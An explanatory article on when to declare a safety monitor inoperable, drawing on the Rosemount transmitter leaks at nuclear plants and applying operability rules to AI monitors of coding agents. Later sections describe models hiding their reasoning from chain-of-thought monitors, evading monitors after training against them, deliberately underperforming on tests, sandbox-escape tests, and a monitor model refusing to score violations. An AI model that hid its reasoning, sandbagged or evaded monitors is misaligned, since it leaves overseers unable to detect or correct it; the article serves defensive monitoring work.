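# When to declare a safety monitor unreliable: operability rules for monitors whose inputs may degrade silently

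## What it means for a safety monitor to be operable

A safety monitor is a person, program or model that watches a system and raises an alarm, or stops the system, when it detects signs of danger. Monitors in a nuclear reactor read pressures and flows, those in satellite navigation check the signals aircraft use, and those at AI companies read what a model writes and does. All of them depend on inputs that can degrade silently, which means losing information without an error message or any visible fault. An operability rule sets out in advance how much measured loss puts a monitor out of service, even if it has not yet missed anything, and what its operators must then do.

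US nuclear regulation has included operability rules for more than half a century. A fault in pressure instruments that became known in the 1980s shows why such rules have to cover a monitor's inputs as well as the monitor.

### The Rosemount transmitters

Millstone Unit 3, a reactor in Connecticut, circulates its cooling water through four loops. Three transmitters in each loop measured the flow and sent their readings to the reactor protection system, an automatic monitor that shut the reactor down when two of the three showed low flow. Five of these transmitters failed during the plant's first operating cycle. Northeast Utilities, the plant's owner, told the regulator in its *Report of Substantial Safety Hazard* (1988) that they had failed "nonconservatively", meaning in the direction that delays a shutdown. All five were the same Rosemount model and had similar serial numbers. Rosemount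 still attributed the failures to chance, and the owner recognized a trend only after the fifth.

The cause was a slow oil leak through a failed seal between glass and metal in the faulty transmitters. *Data Search and Screening Review* (Houghton, 1994) describes how the sensing cell works. A thin diaphragm in the middle of the cell has silicone oil on both sides. Water pressure pushes on an outer diaphragm, and the oil transmits the push to the middle diaphragm, which moves by at most 0.004 inches (about 0.1 millimeters). Capacitor plates detect the movement, and electronics convert it into a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, pointed out in *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) that nobody could confirm a leak by eye without destroying the sealed module.

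A cell that is short of oil passes on pressure changes late or incompletely. This hardly shows in steady operation, because the pressure barely changes and a slow transmitter has time to settle close to the right value. The electronics still work and the current stays within its normal range, but the transmitter can no longer follow a sudden drop, as the protection system needs it to in an accident. H. M. Hashemian, who runs a company that tests such instruments, gives an example in Power Magazine's *Accurately measure the dynamic response of pressure instruments*. After a coolant pump stopped at one plant, one flow transmitter followed the falling flow promptly and another responded extremely slowly. Later analysis confirmed that the slow one had lost oil.

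NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989) lists some symptoms that did appear earlier: a slow drift of about a quarter of a percent or more per month, slower response, and a decrease in signal noise. The noise is small jitter caused by turbulence in the water, so a leaking transmitter could produce a smoother trace than a sound one, and an operator could easily mistake that for a sign that the transmitter was working well. The notice also warns that some failures might not be detectable while the plant is running.

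Operators at Millstone found four of the five failures through channel checks, which compare instruments measuring the same quantity. This method works only while the other instruments are sound. Three transmitters of the same model, under the same pressure, may lose oil together and still give matching readings. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it was one of the NRC's main worries about the leaks. The other was that an undetected failure harms a safety system more than a detected one, because operators repair or work around faults they know about.

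Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, which operated Millstone, estimated in *Rosemount Transmitters* (1989) how much the leaks had reduced the plant's protection. For two accidents, a broken coolant pump shaft and a seized pump rotor, the chance that the protection system would be unavailable when needed could have risen by a factor of 64, from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 300. The calculation was deliberately pessimistic. It assumed that the five leaking transmitters could have gone unnoticed for up to 18 months, compared with the 16 hours it took as usual for noticing a random failure. Weighted over all the transients the plant was designed for, the increase was only 12%, and the company concluded that the plant had not operated unsafely.

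An owner's estimate of its own plant deserves some caution, but the gap between the two figures has a clear explanation. Every flow transmitter in each loop was a Rosemount, and the plant's safety analysis relied only on flow signals for those two accidents. Losing an input without noticing does the most harm where nothing else covers the same danger, and an average over all dangers can hide this.

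In 1990 the NRC asked plants to replace transmitters from suspect manufacturing lots in their main protection systems and to search past calibration records for signs of leakage. For the rest it asked for "enhanced surveillance", which meant looking for sustained drift, sluggish response after a disturbance or during calibration, and changes in noise. Plants also had to write "operability acceptance criteria" and apply them to any transmitter with symptoms. If a transmitter did not meet the criteria, the plant was to follow its operating rules for that equipment or, if the rules did not cover it, replace the transmitter at the earliest opportunity.

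Two years later the regulator judged this insufficient. NRC's *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) asked plants to replace the affected transmitters or check them at fixed intervals, which depended mostly on operating pressure, because high pressure had turned out to be the dominant factor in oil loss:

| Normal operating pressure | Use | Interval if the plant kept the transmitter |
|---|---|---|
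| Above 1,500 psi | Reactor trip and emergency actuation | Monthly |
| Above 1,500 psi | Other safety-related uses | Quarterly |
| Above 500 and up to 1,500 psi | Safety-related uses, until past the main risk period | At most 24 months, or monthly for trip and emergency actuation in boiling-water reactors |
| 500 psi or below | Any | At the plant's discretion |

Plants could extend some of the shorter intervals to 24 months if they justified it in writing. The NRC also warned that the ordinary calibration schedule might be too slow to catch a leak, and that the checks had to be accurate enough to compare with the manufacturer's drift figures. A check too coarse to detect the expected change gives no protection, however often the plant repeats it.

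Houghton counted 73 oil-loss failures among 4,369 transmitters, or about one in sixty, between July 1988 and June 1993. Failures peaked in 1990 and then declined. The count can include only leaks that someone noticed and reported. The NRC recorded the matter as resolved in *Issue 176* and issued no new requirements.

### Failed, degraded and inoperable

"Not working properly" can describe several different conditions of a leaking transmitter. Operability rules distinguish these conditions because they require different responses.

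A failed monitor is one that cannot do its job. The sluggish transmitter in Hashemian's example still had power and was sending a reading, but it had in effect failed as a detector of sudden flow loss.

A degraded monitor has lost some capability or no longer meets every standard it was qualified to, but it may still be able to do its job. NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), a manual for inspectors, lists aging, corrosion and improper operation among the causes. Designers leave margins so that some loss of quality does not immediately defeat the safety function, and the manual therefore has a category for equipment that is "operable but degraded". A transmitter that has drifted slightly but still follows a test pressure at full speed over its whole range would belong in this category. The plant may keep relying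 on it, but must schedule a repair and keep reviewing whether the reasons for relying on it still hold.

A monitor is inoperable when its operators can no longer count on it to perform its specified safety function, the task they rely on it for. The NRC tells inspectors that equipment can be inoperable even if it would work now, and gives the example of an emergency diesel generator. The generator passes its monthly test, which lasts a few hours, but vibration readings from a bearing lead engineers to conclude that it would not keep running for the 30 days an accident might require. It could pass several more monthly tests and still be inoperable, because a test of a few hours doesn't show whether it can run for 30 days.

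Every failed monitor is inoperable, and so are some degraded ones. A monitor can also be inoperable without a confirmed fault if the evidence that it can do its job becomes too weak. The NRC's rewritten manual, *Operability Determinations* (2019), no longer defines "degraded condition", but it keeps the rule that equipment is either operable or inoperable, with no indeterminate state between them. The standard for "operable" is reasonable assurance, which means a high degree of confidence but not certainty. Equipment found operable keeps that status until there is evidence against it.

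Allowing only two states, operable and inoperable, forces somebody to decide whether the plant can still rely on a monitor that is gradually getting worse. With a third status such as "under investigation", a plant could go on relying on a doubtful monitor for as long as the investigation lasted.

### The definition and its support clause

US nuclear plants take their definition of "operable" from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a model set of operating rules that plants adapt for their own licenses. A system or device is operable "when it is capable of performing its specified safety function(s)". The definition also requires that "all necessary attendant instrumentation" be able to do its part, along with the controls, electrical power, cooling water, lubrication and any other auxiliary equipment the device needs for that function.

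The first half ties operability to a particular task, which usually has numerical requirements. For the system that shuts down a reactor, one of these is a response time. The NRC measures it from when the monitored quantity passes the trip setting at the sensor to when the coils that hold the control rods lose their voltage. A transmitter that reports a low flow several seconds late uses up that time, so it may be unable to perform its specified function, and therefore be inoperable, even though its final reading is accurate.

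The second half of the definition matters most for silent degradation. In the Rosemount case, the logic that compared three flow signals and ordered a shutdown worked correctly. An engineer who tested only the logic, by feeding it artificial signals, would have passed it every time. Passing that test does not make the monitor operable under the definition, because the logic cannot perform its function without transmitters that follow the flow. US regulations also impose an engineering standard on protection systems that, as the NRC summarizes it, requires a plant to have a means of checking each input sensor, with a high degree of confidence, while the reactor is running.

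The clause has a practical origin. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) explains that the rules for each safety system covered outages of that system but not of whatever supported it, such as power or cooling. There were too many possible combinations of outages to list. A general definition covers them all, including those nobody had anticipated. People who write rules for newer kinds of monitor face much the same problem, since they cannot list every way an input might go bad.

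Taken literally, the clause also means that if one emergency generator is out of service, every pump and valve that depends on it for emergency power becomes inoperable too, and each triggers its own required actions. The model rules of 1980 therefore allowed equipment that lacked only its emergency or only its normal power source to count as operable, provided that the other source worked and all the redundant equipment was operable as well.

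### Where the idea sits in US law

These definitions rest on a federal regulation that dates from 1968, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.36. It requires every reactor license to include technical specifications, and lists what they must contain. According to the online edition, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, the contents include the following:

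- *Safety limits* are bounds on important quantities, such as those that protect the physical barriers around radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, it must shut down and may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.
- *Limiting safety system settings* are the values at which automatic protection acts. They must lie far enough from the safety limit for the protection to correct the situation in time.
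- *Limiting conditions for operation* set the minimum that the equipment must be able to do for the plant to run safely. When a plant does not meet one, it must shut down or take the remedial action that its specifications allow.
- *Surveillance requirements* prescribe the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the equipment still meets those conditions.

Operability belongs with the limiting conditions, which concern the equipment and can be breached even when every pressure and temperature in the reactor is normal. The regulation also lists the items that need a limiting condition, and the first is the instrumentation that detects and indicates a significant degradation of the boundary holding the reactor's coolant. This instrumentation is a monitor, and its own condition can be a legal reason to stop the plant.

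### Monitors for AI systems

The inputs to monitors for AI systems can also degrade silently. Four kinds of monitor are relevant here, and each can keep running without a software fault while its input gets worse.

One kind of safety monitor is a language model that scores another model's actions and chain of thought (the text a model writes before it answers or acts) for signs of misbehavior. If later training leads the watched model to write down less of its reasoning, or to write reasoning that no longer reflects how it makes decisions, the monitor still receives fluent text and returns a score.

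A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output. Developers train the probe to recognize the pattern that accompanies a concept such as deception. When they retrain the model, the same concept may produce a different pattern, but the probe still applies weights fitted to the old one.

An output classifier reads a model's finished answers and flags harmful ones. It can miss harmful content when users switch to a language, a code or a file format that was rare in its training data.

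A camera check examines images for dangers such as a person in a vehicle's path. Dirt, fog, glare or an out-of-focus lens can remove the detail it needs while frames keep arriving at the full rate and in the correct format.

The problem is harder for AI models than for reactors because the model itself produces the reasoning, activations and answers that its monitors read. Retraining the model can alter all of these at once, so a developer can make a monitor inoperable without changing the monitor's code, and perhaps without thinking about the monitor at all.

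### The alarm threshold and the operability limit

A monitor has two thresholds that are easy to confuse. The alarm threshold is the score at which the monitor flags the system it watches. The operability limit is the measured level of performance or input quality below which the monitor itself counts as inoperable. These correspond roughly to the limiting safety system setting and the limiting condition for operation in 10 CFR 50.36.

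Suppose an output classifier gives every answer a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any answer that scores at least 0.80, its alarm threshold. Its developer also requires it to block at least 90% of test answers known to be dangerous. The percentage it blocks is its catch rate, and 90% is the operability limit. In March the classifier blocks 96 of 100 test answers. In April many users start writing in a language the classifier has rarely processed. The developer translates the test answers into that language, and the classifier blocks only 74 of them.

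On the same day in April, no real answer has scored above 0.35, so none has reached the alarm threshold. But under the operability limit, the classifier is out of service for that language, and its low scores are no longer good evidence that the answers are safe. When a monitor raises no alarms, there may be no danger, or the monitor may have lost the ability to detect it. The live scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

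A score above 0.80 requires the developer to act on one answer, while a catch rate below 90% requires action on the monitor and on everything that relies on it, perhaps by sending answers in that language to human reviewers until the developer has repaired the classifier. Lowering the alarm threshold instead, say to 0.60, may let the classifier catch more of the dangerous answers, but it will usually raise the false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the classifier flags. The developer also won't know the catch rate at the new threshold until someone measures it.

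## Writing down what the monitor must do and what it depends on

The output classifier that blocked only 74 of 100 translated test answers was out of service because its developer had already required it to block 90. Without that requirement, people could have disagreed about whether 74 was enough. An operability rule therefore starts with a written specification of what the monitor must do, what it depends on to do it, the conditions under which its performance has been measured, and the changes after which those measurements are no longer valid.

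### A safety function that a test can contradict

A monitor for a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software largely on its own, needs a testable requirement. "Detect misbehavior by the agent" is too vague for any test to show that the monitor has failed. The requirement should specify the dangerous behavior, the catch rate, the false alarm rate, the time allowed and the operating conditions.

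The behavior should be narrow enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened. They would probably agree about "copies an access key to a machine outside the company's network" but disagree about "acts deceptively". If the monitor covers several behaviors, each needs its own catch rate. Otherwise a good average can hide that the monitor misses nearly every case of one behavior, as the average at Millstone hid a 64-fold increase for two accidents.

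A catch rate also needs a unit, such as runs or actions. An agent's run on one task can include hundreds of actions. If a monitor flags one of five dangerous actions in a run, it has caught the run but missed four of the actions. Counting runs makes sense when an alarm stops the whole run before the harm occurs.

How quickly the monitor must respond depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. It can take hours to flag a bad code change that is waiting for review, but it must catch an attempt to send an access key out of the network before the key leaves, because nobody can retrieve it afterward. Response time should be measured from the dangerous action to the moment something stops it, just as the response time for a reactor shutdown is measured from the sensor to the control-rod coils. A correct score that arrives after 30 seconds is too late to stop a command that finishes in two seconds,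 unless the agent has to wait for the score before running the command.

The false alarm rate determines how much work the reviewers have. If a company's agents complete 20,000 runs a day, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 0.5% produces about 100 false alarms a day. Larger operations need much lower rates. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. A false alarm rate of 0.5% would have produced about 50 per 10,000. A monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses many problems, so the specification needs both the false alarm rate and the miss rate.

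### Inputs, support conditions and tested ranges

The specification should list every input and the range over which the monitor was tested on it. For a pressure transmitter, this is a range of pressures and rates of change. The range is harder to describe for images and text. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives the example of an object detector designed for certain lighting conditions. Deciding whether an image meets those conditions is much harder than checking that a number lies between two bounds, and current technology may not be able to do it. The developer can instead specify a narrower range that an instrument can check, such as a minimum reading on a light meter next to the camera, or install lamps so that the light is always sufficient.

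Broad labels are not very useful as ranges. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, rejects "indoor operation" as a boundary because it omits things that directly affect risk, such as the robot's tools, its load and how close people come. The label "internal coding tasks" has the same weakness for a coding agent.

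The specification also has to include how often each kind of input occurs, not only the outer limits of the inputs. Adelard argues for this because systems that learn from data usually perform better on the kinds of input that were common in training. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs with short transcripts and 60% of those with long ones. If 90% of the dangerous runs are short, the overall catch rate is 91.5%. If users start to set longer tasks and only half are short, it falls to 77.5%. A monitor that was required to catch 90% would now fail that requirement, even though the monitor hasn't changed and every transcript is still within the tested limits.

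Support conditions are whatever else the monitor needs, as in the second half of the nuclear definition of "operable". For the coding monitor, they include the software that assembles the transcript, the log that records the agent's commands, the server that runs the monitor, and reviewers who are awake to read its alarms. If the log drops one command in ten, the monitor may score the other nine perfectly and still miss a harmful command because it never received it.

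### Changes that void a test

Some events should invalidate a test result immediately, even without signs of trouble. Adelard explains that a new version of a model is one such event because a test applies only to the version tested. A change to the training data, the model or the training process can alter a learned system's behavior in ways that nobody can feasibly predict and that may seem unrelated to the change. By contrast, engineers can show relatively easily that a repair to conventional software has not introduced faults elsewhere.

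*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists further changes after which a safety claim can lapse without an obvious failure, including a replaced or recalibrated sensor, new tools, new kinds of task or user, and updated supporting software. For monitors that read a model's text, the list should also include changes to the model's architecture or training method, especially those that affect how it writes its reasoning, and transcripts longer than any in the test.

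The two works differ somewhat on how much retesting should follow a change. The framework for physical AI allows targeted tests after minor changes and calls for re-evaluating the whole system only after major ones. Adelard expects changes to learned components to need more extensive retesting than changes to ordinary software. The difference matters most when a developer retrains the monitored model, since even a minor update can alter every input to the monitor at once. The more cautious view seems right here, so any retraining should void the test. A repair to the reviewers' alarm screen, however, might need only a check that alarms still reach them.

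Events of this kind are easier to notice than symptoms, because a developer knows when it has retrained a model or given it a new tool. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not know, so its specification should name an exact version and a way to confirm that this version is running.

Listing voiding events in advance also settles what counts as evidence against a monitor, which people under pressure to keep working could otherwise dispute. If the specification says that a new model version voids the test, the test is void when that version arrives, and no further evidence is needed.

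### Transcripts that outgrow the test

Longer transcripts are easy to overlook, because a monitor can accept them without raising an error and nobody has to install anything new. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length on records of an AI agent making bank transfers for a user. These records typically ran to 20,000 or 30,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The researchers inserted harmless email and file searches until some records exceeded 50,000 tokens. For each record with a violation, they also made a harmless version that was otherwise identical.

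Seven of Anthropic's Claude models acted as monitors and scored each record from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The study used four kinds of violation, placed at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 records generated for each combination of length and position. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the harmful records minus that of the harmless ones.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as an ordinary monitor, reading the whole record at once, the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless versions shrank almost to zero above 50,000 tokens. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave the harmless versions higher scores than the harmful ones. An operator could easily think such a monitor is working, because it still raises alarms, perhaps more than before, even though its scores no longer separate dangerous runs from harmless ones. Moving the alarm threshold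 then does little good, since it adds or removes true and false alarms together.

A second design worked better. One model call extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger, and another judged only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, this design kept the gap above 1.5 points even in the longest records, although the weakest model gained little on the harder kinds. The record length a monitor can handle therefore depends on its design, so testing one design doesn't show what length another can handle.

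Yang and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to score one kind of violation in every test up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of longer tests, apparently because it treated the scoring request as a request to help with the crime. A specification should define how to count a missing score. The safe choice is to count it as a miss on a dangerous run.

The experiment tested only one type of task, with models older than the best of late 2026, so its token counts can't be taken as limits for other monitors. The added material also changed the mix of actions in most of the long records, which makes it harder to attribute the results to length alone. However, the mix barely changed for one of the two kinds of violation where the gap shrank most.

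A developer can find the input length limit for its own monitor using a method from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which defines a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it still meets a set reliability threshold on a defined workload. The developer tests the monitor in length bands, using tasks matched in difficulty across the bands, and repeats each test because a single pass is weak evidence. It then sets the working limit some way below the longest length that passed. The maximum a supplier advertises is a poor guide. In LONGCODEU, a benchmark of nine models cited in the same work, understanding of code declined substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models could nominally accept between 128,000 and a million.

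### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

A long list of inputs and ranges is useful only if someone notices when an entry stops being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, provides a way to notice this. UL, the organization behind it, says the standard's scope includes mining and farm vehicles and light drones. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

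A *safety performance indicator* is a metric and a threshold tied to one of these claims. If the measured value breaches the threshold, the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of the objects it should detect. This miss rate becomes an indicator only when the safety case includes a claim about how well that camera must perform and a threshold at which the claim fails, because 1% may be acceptable in a vehicle whose other sensors cover the gap and unacceptable in another.

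*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a breached indicator shows its claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. For instance, an indicator of dropped log entries would miss entries that arrive complete but in the wrong order. The paper therefore proposes indicators that check the other indicators. One looks for a breach high in the argument, such as an accident, with no breach of anything below it. In that case the lower indicators gave no warning, and more are needed. For the coding monitor, the equivalent would be a dangerous run that a reviewer finds by chance while every measured input is within its range.

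UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened (such as collisions), from leading indicators, which can change before harm happens (such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor). It does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires developers to consider, with each software update, whether the indicators need updating. Developers must link indicator data to the software version that produced it, since good results from an old version can't support a claim about its replacement.

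Koopman and Kane stress that an indicator is not quite the same as a safety monitor. If the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometers, a single incident is not a reason for one car to stop. Only the whole fleet's record can show whether incidents are exceeding that rate. A breach of an operability limit takes the monitor out of service, whereas a breached indicator shows a fault in the safety case's argument that someone has to correct. If that argument includes the claim that the monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous runs, one measurement can serve both as the indicator and as the check on the operability limit.

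A breach without an owner may lead to nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out five entries for each condition that a developer watches:

- the assumption or constraint
- the signal used to assess it, and how often it updates
- the threshold or rule that shows the assumption no longer holds
- the response and its deadline
- the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event.

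The deadline has to come while a safe response is still possible. The framework also requires a description of how each monitor behaves when it fails, since outdated information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts can all make it ineffective.

### Dependencies of reading a model's reasoning

A monitor that reads a chain of thought depends, unusually, on the watched system writing down the reasoning it uses. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, states this dependency as an argument with two claims: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that monitoring will detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible.

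The argument can hold even if some of the written reasoning is inaccurate. Models sometimes omit considerations that determined an answer, or write a justification after reaching it. Schulz relies on work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the written reasoning to reach the result. If a dangerous task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps, irrelevant text elsewhere does not weaken the argument.

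Developers can test the first claim by running their tests of dangerous abilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. These tests will overstate what the model can do without written reasoning if it uses its answer as a scratchpad, and understate it if the model deliberately underperforms or isn't allowed to write meaningless filler text, which can give a model extra room to compute. Developers can test the second claim by giving the model increasing help in hiding its reasoning and measuring whether the monitor still detects it. In the tests by Emmons and colleagues, enough reinforcement learning (training by reward) against the monitor let the model evade it completely.

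Schulz concludes from this that a monitor for wide deployment must withstand every aid a prompt could supply, because deployed models will probably encounter published descriptions of hiding methods. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training has already pushed a model toward hiding its reasoning, and Schulz treats this as an open problem. A model that conceals its abilities during tests could undermine conclusions on both points.

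The argument also depends on developers continuing to build models that reason in language, or in something people can translate into it. A specification can list each of these dependencies as an assumption, along with a test for it or an event that would void it. The argument suits harms that take many steps, such as building a biological weapon or escaping from a server. Copying an access key may take one command, which an agent can issue without writing any reasoning. For harms like that, the first claim fails, and the monitor has to detect the harm from the agent's actions.

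### A one-page specification

The table below specifies a monitor for a company's coding agent. The company and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor and watched system | Monitor model version 3 with prompt version 12, reading every run of coding agent version 7 |
| Dangerous behaviors | (a) Copying an access key outside the company network, or trying to; (b) switching off or altering the agent's own logs |
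| Unit | One run, from the user's task to the agent's last action; a missing score on a dangerous run counts as a miss |
| Catch rate | At least 90% for each behavior, in each band of transcript length |
| False alarm rate | At most 0.5% of harmless runs, or about 100 a day at 20,000 runs |
| Time allowed | Score within 30 seconds; commands that reach outside the network or change the logs wait for it |
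| Operating conditions | Tasks in the company's own code, instructions in English, transcripts up to 50,000 tokens, nine runs in ten below 20,000 |
| Input 1: chain of thought | Complete and unedited; tested on English text from agent version 7 |
| Input 2: actions | Every command and its output; tested with the agent's current 14 tools |
| Test results | Lowest catch rate in any band: 94% with both inputs, 71% with actions alone; longest transcripts tested: 60,000 tokens |
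| Support conditions | Command log, transcript assembly, monitor server, two reviewers on duty at all times |
| Events that void the test | Any retraining or new version of the agent or monitor; a changed architecture or training method; a new tool; a changed monitor prompt; a new way of shortening transcripts; use above 50,000 tokens |
| Owner | Head of agent safety |

Three of the assumptions need watching while the agent works, and each has the five entries from the framework:

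| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts stay within the working limit | Token count, before each score | More than 50,000 | Pause the run at once; a reviewer reads it before it continues | Reviewer on duty |
| The monitor receives every command | Commands in the server's own log compared with those in the transcript, hourly | Any command missing | Hold the affected runs' code changes within one hour | Log engineer on call |
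| The agent writes out its reasoning | Share of runs with no chain of thought, daily | More than 2% | Retest the monitor within two days | Head of agent safety |

The two catch rates in the test results show how much the monitor depends on each input. With actions alone, its catch rate is well below 90%, so it can perform its specified function only while the chain of thought remains informative. The third assumption covers part of this dependency. Checking it would reveal an agent that stopped writing its reasoning, but not one that kept writing fluent text that had less and less to do with its actions. With the assumptions written down, a developer can see this gap and schedule a test for it before relying on the monitor.

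Following the list of voiding events will sometimes be inconvenient. Suppose the company wants to give the agent an email tool on a Friday afternoon. Nobody has tested the monitor on email, which is also a new route for an access key to leave the network. Testing the monitor only on runs that use email would not be enough, because the agent might now email what it used to send by a command that the monitor recognized. Under this specification, the company can test the monitor first, keep the tool switched off, or treat the monitor as inoperable as soon as the tool goes live.

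## Testing the monitor with known cases

The coding monitor's specification requires it to catch at least 90% of dangerous runs. Its everyday results can't show whether it does, because nobody knows how many dangerous runs it has missed. The developer has to test it on cases with known answers, often enough to discover a drop in performance early. US nuclear plants do this with surveillance tests, which are scheduled checks that a monitor still performs its function. There are three kinds, and each has a counterpart for monitors of AI systems.

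### Three nuclear tests

The quickest test is the channel check, the comparison between instruments that exposed four of the five leaking transmitters at Millstone. One plant's technical specifications, published by the NRC, use the term "instrument check", which also covers watching how a single instrument behaves in operation.

In a functional test, a technician injects a simulated signal and confirms that the equipment responds, including any alarm or automatic action. The test does not check anything upstream of the point where the signal enters. The same plant's specifications put that point at the primary sensor. Another NRC license document specifies only that the signal enters the channel, which is the chain of equipment from sensor to alarm. In 1986, NRC staff took the position that the test must include every component downstream, up to the point where signals from separate channels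 combine.

In calibration, technicians compare the whole channel's output with known values of the quantity it measures and adjust the output until it is accurate enough. Calibration takes the most work of the three tests, but only it uses an outside standard. One reactor's specifications, also from the NRC, justify annual calibration because it detects long-term drift that comparing channels does not. Comparing transmitters with a known pressure reveals drift even when they have drifted together.

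Nuclear plants run quick tests more often than laborious ones. Under a schedule published by the NRC, operators check the containment pressure channels every shift, test them monthly and calibrate them once per refueling cycle.

### The counterparts for AI monitors

| Nuclear test | Counterpart for an AI monitor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument check | Agreement between independent monitors on the same runs | A loss that affects all the monitors |
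| Functional test | Seeded transcripts, which contain a known danger | Faults upstream of the point where the transcript enters, and dangers unlike the seeded ones |
| Calibration | A full monitorability evaluation | Differences between the test tasks and real use |

Agreement between monitors is informative only if they can fail separately. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, one that reads only the agent's actions and final answer, and one that reads everything. The first two share no input, so they come closest to being independent. Suppose the action monitor normally flags 2% of the runs that the chain-of-thought monitor passes, and this share rises to 6%. The chain of thought may have become less informative, so the developer has a reason to investigate even if no one has found a missed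 danger yet.

Two monitors with separate inputs may still have the same blind spots if they run on the same underlying model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Agreement between two monitors also doesn't show that either one works, because they agree perfectly when both have stopped flagging anything.

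Seeded transcripts avoid this problem because the developer knows the right answer. As in a nuclear plant, how much a test covers depends on where the test case enters the system. Giving the monitor a finished transcript tests only the scoring. In a more complete test, an agent carries out a harmless imitation of the forbidden act, such as sending a fake access key to an outside machine that the company owns. This also tests the command log, the software that assembles the transcript, the pause before the command runs and the reviewers who read the alarm. If the log drops one command in ten, the simpler test will never reveal the fault, but repeated runs of the more complete test eventually will.

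Running such imitations everywhere agents work also tests coverage. Even a monitor with an excellent catch rate can't catch anything in a deployment that isn't connected to it. monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first among the claims they want independent evaluators to test. They say a developer should have monitors in all its internal deployments.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches exactly 90% of dangerous runs, and the developer wants to show that a monitor does better than that. The chance that this monitor catches all of *n* independent cases is 0.9ⁿ. For ten cases the chance is 35%, so a perfect score on ten cases is weak evidence. To bring the chance down to 5%, the developer needs

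0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

or 29 cases. This is what 95% confidence means here: a monitor with a catch rate of 90% or less would pass at most one time in twenty. The same calculation gives 59 cases for a catch rate above 95% and 299 for one above 99%. Dividing 3 by the miss rate to be ruled out gives nearly the same answers (30, 60 and 300).

A test can also allow some misses if it has more cases. If *q* is the miss rate to be ruled out and the test allows *k* misses, the chance that an inadequate monitor passes is at most

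P = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases the monitor misses. The smallest *n* that keeps P at or below 5% is as follows:

| Misses allowed | To show more than 90% | To show more than 95% | To show more than 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

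The output classifier blocked 96 of 100 dangerous answers in March. It passes at the 90% level because a test that allows four misses needs at least 89 cases. A score of 95 out of 100 would have fallen just short, because a test that allows five misses needs at least 103 cases.

The developer must choose the row before the test starts. If the developer instead adds 17 cases after seeing one miss in 29, and keeps adding cases after each further miss, a poor monitor has several chances to pass and the true confidence is below 95%.

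Tests that allow no misses need few cases but reject many good monitors. A monitor that catches 96% of dangerous runs has only a 31% chance of passing a test that requires it to catch 29 out of 29. If the test uses 103 cases and allows five misses, the monitor's chance of passing rises to 77%. Both tests protect equally well against accepting a bad monitor, so the benefit of the extra cases is that fewer good monitors fail.

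A specification with several parts needs more test cases. The coding monitor must reach 90% for two behaviors in each band of transcript length. With three bands, this requires six separate tests and at least 174 cases, or 618 if each test allows five misses. Even with 618 cases, a monitor that catches 96% everywhere would pass all six tests only about one time in five, while one that catches 98% would pass about nine times in ten. The monitor therefore has to be clearly better than its requirement, or the developer has to run much larger tests.

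A developer may also need more runs than cases, because when an agent has to produce the dangerous behavior itself, many runs may contain none. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of escapes from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. At that rate, a developer would need about 286 runs to obtain 103 cases, even if every remaining run contained an attempt.

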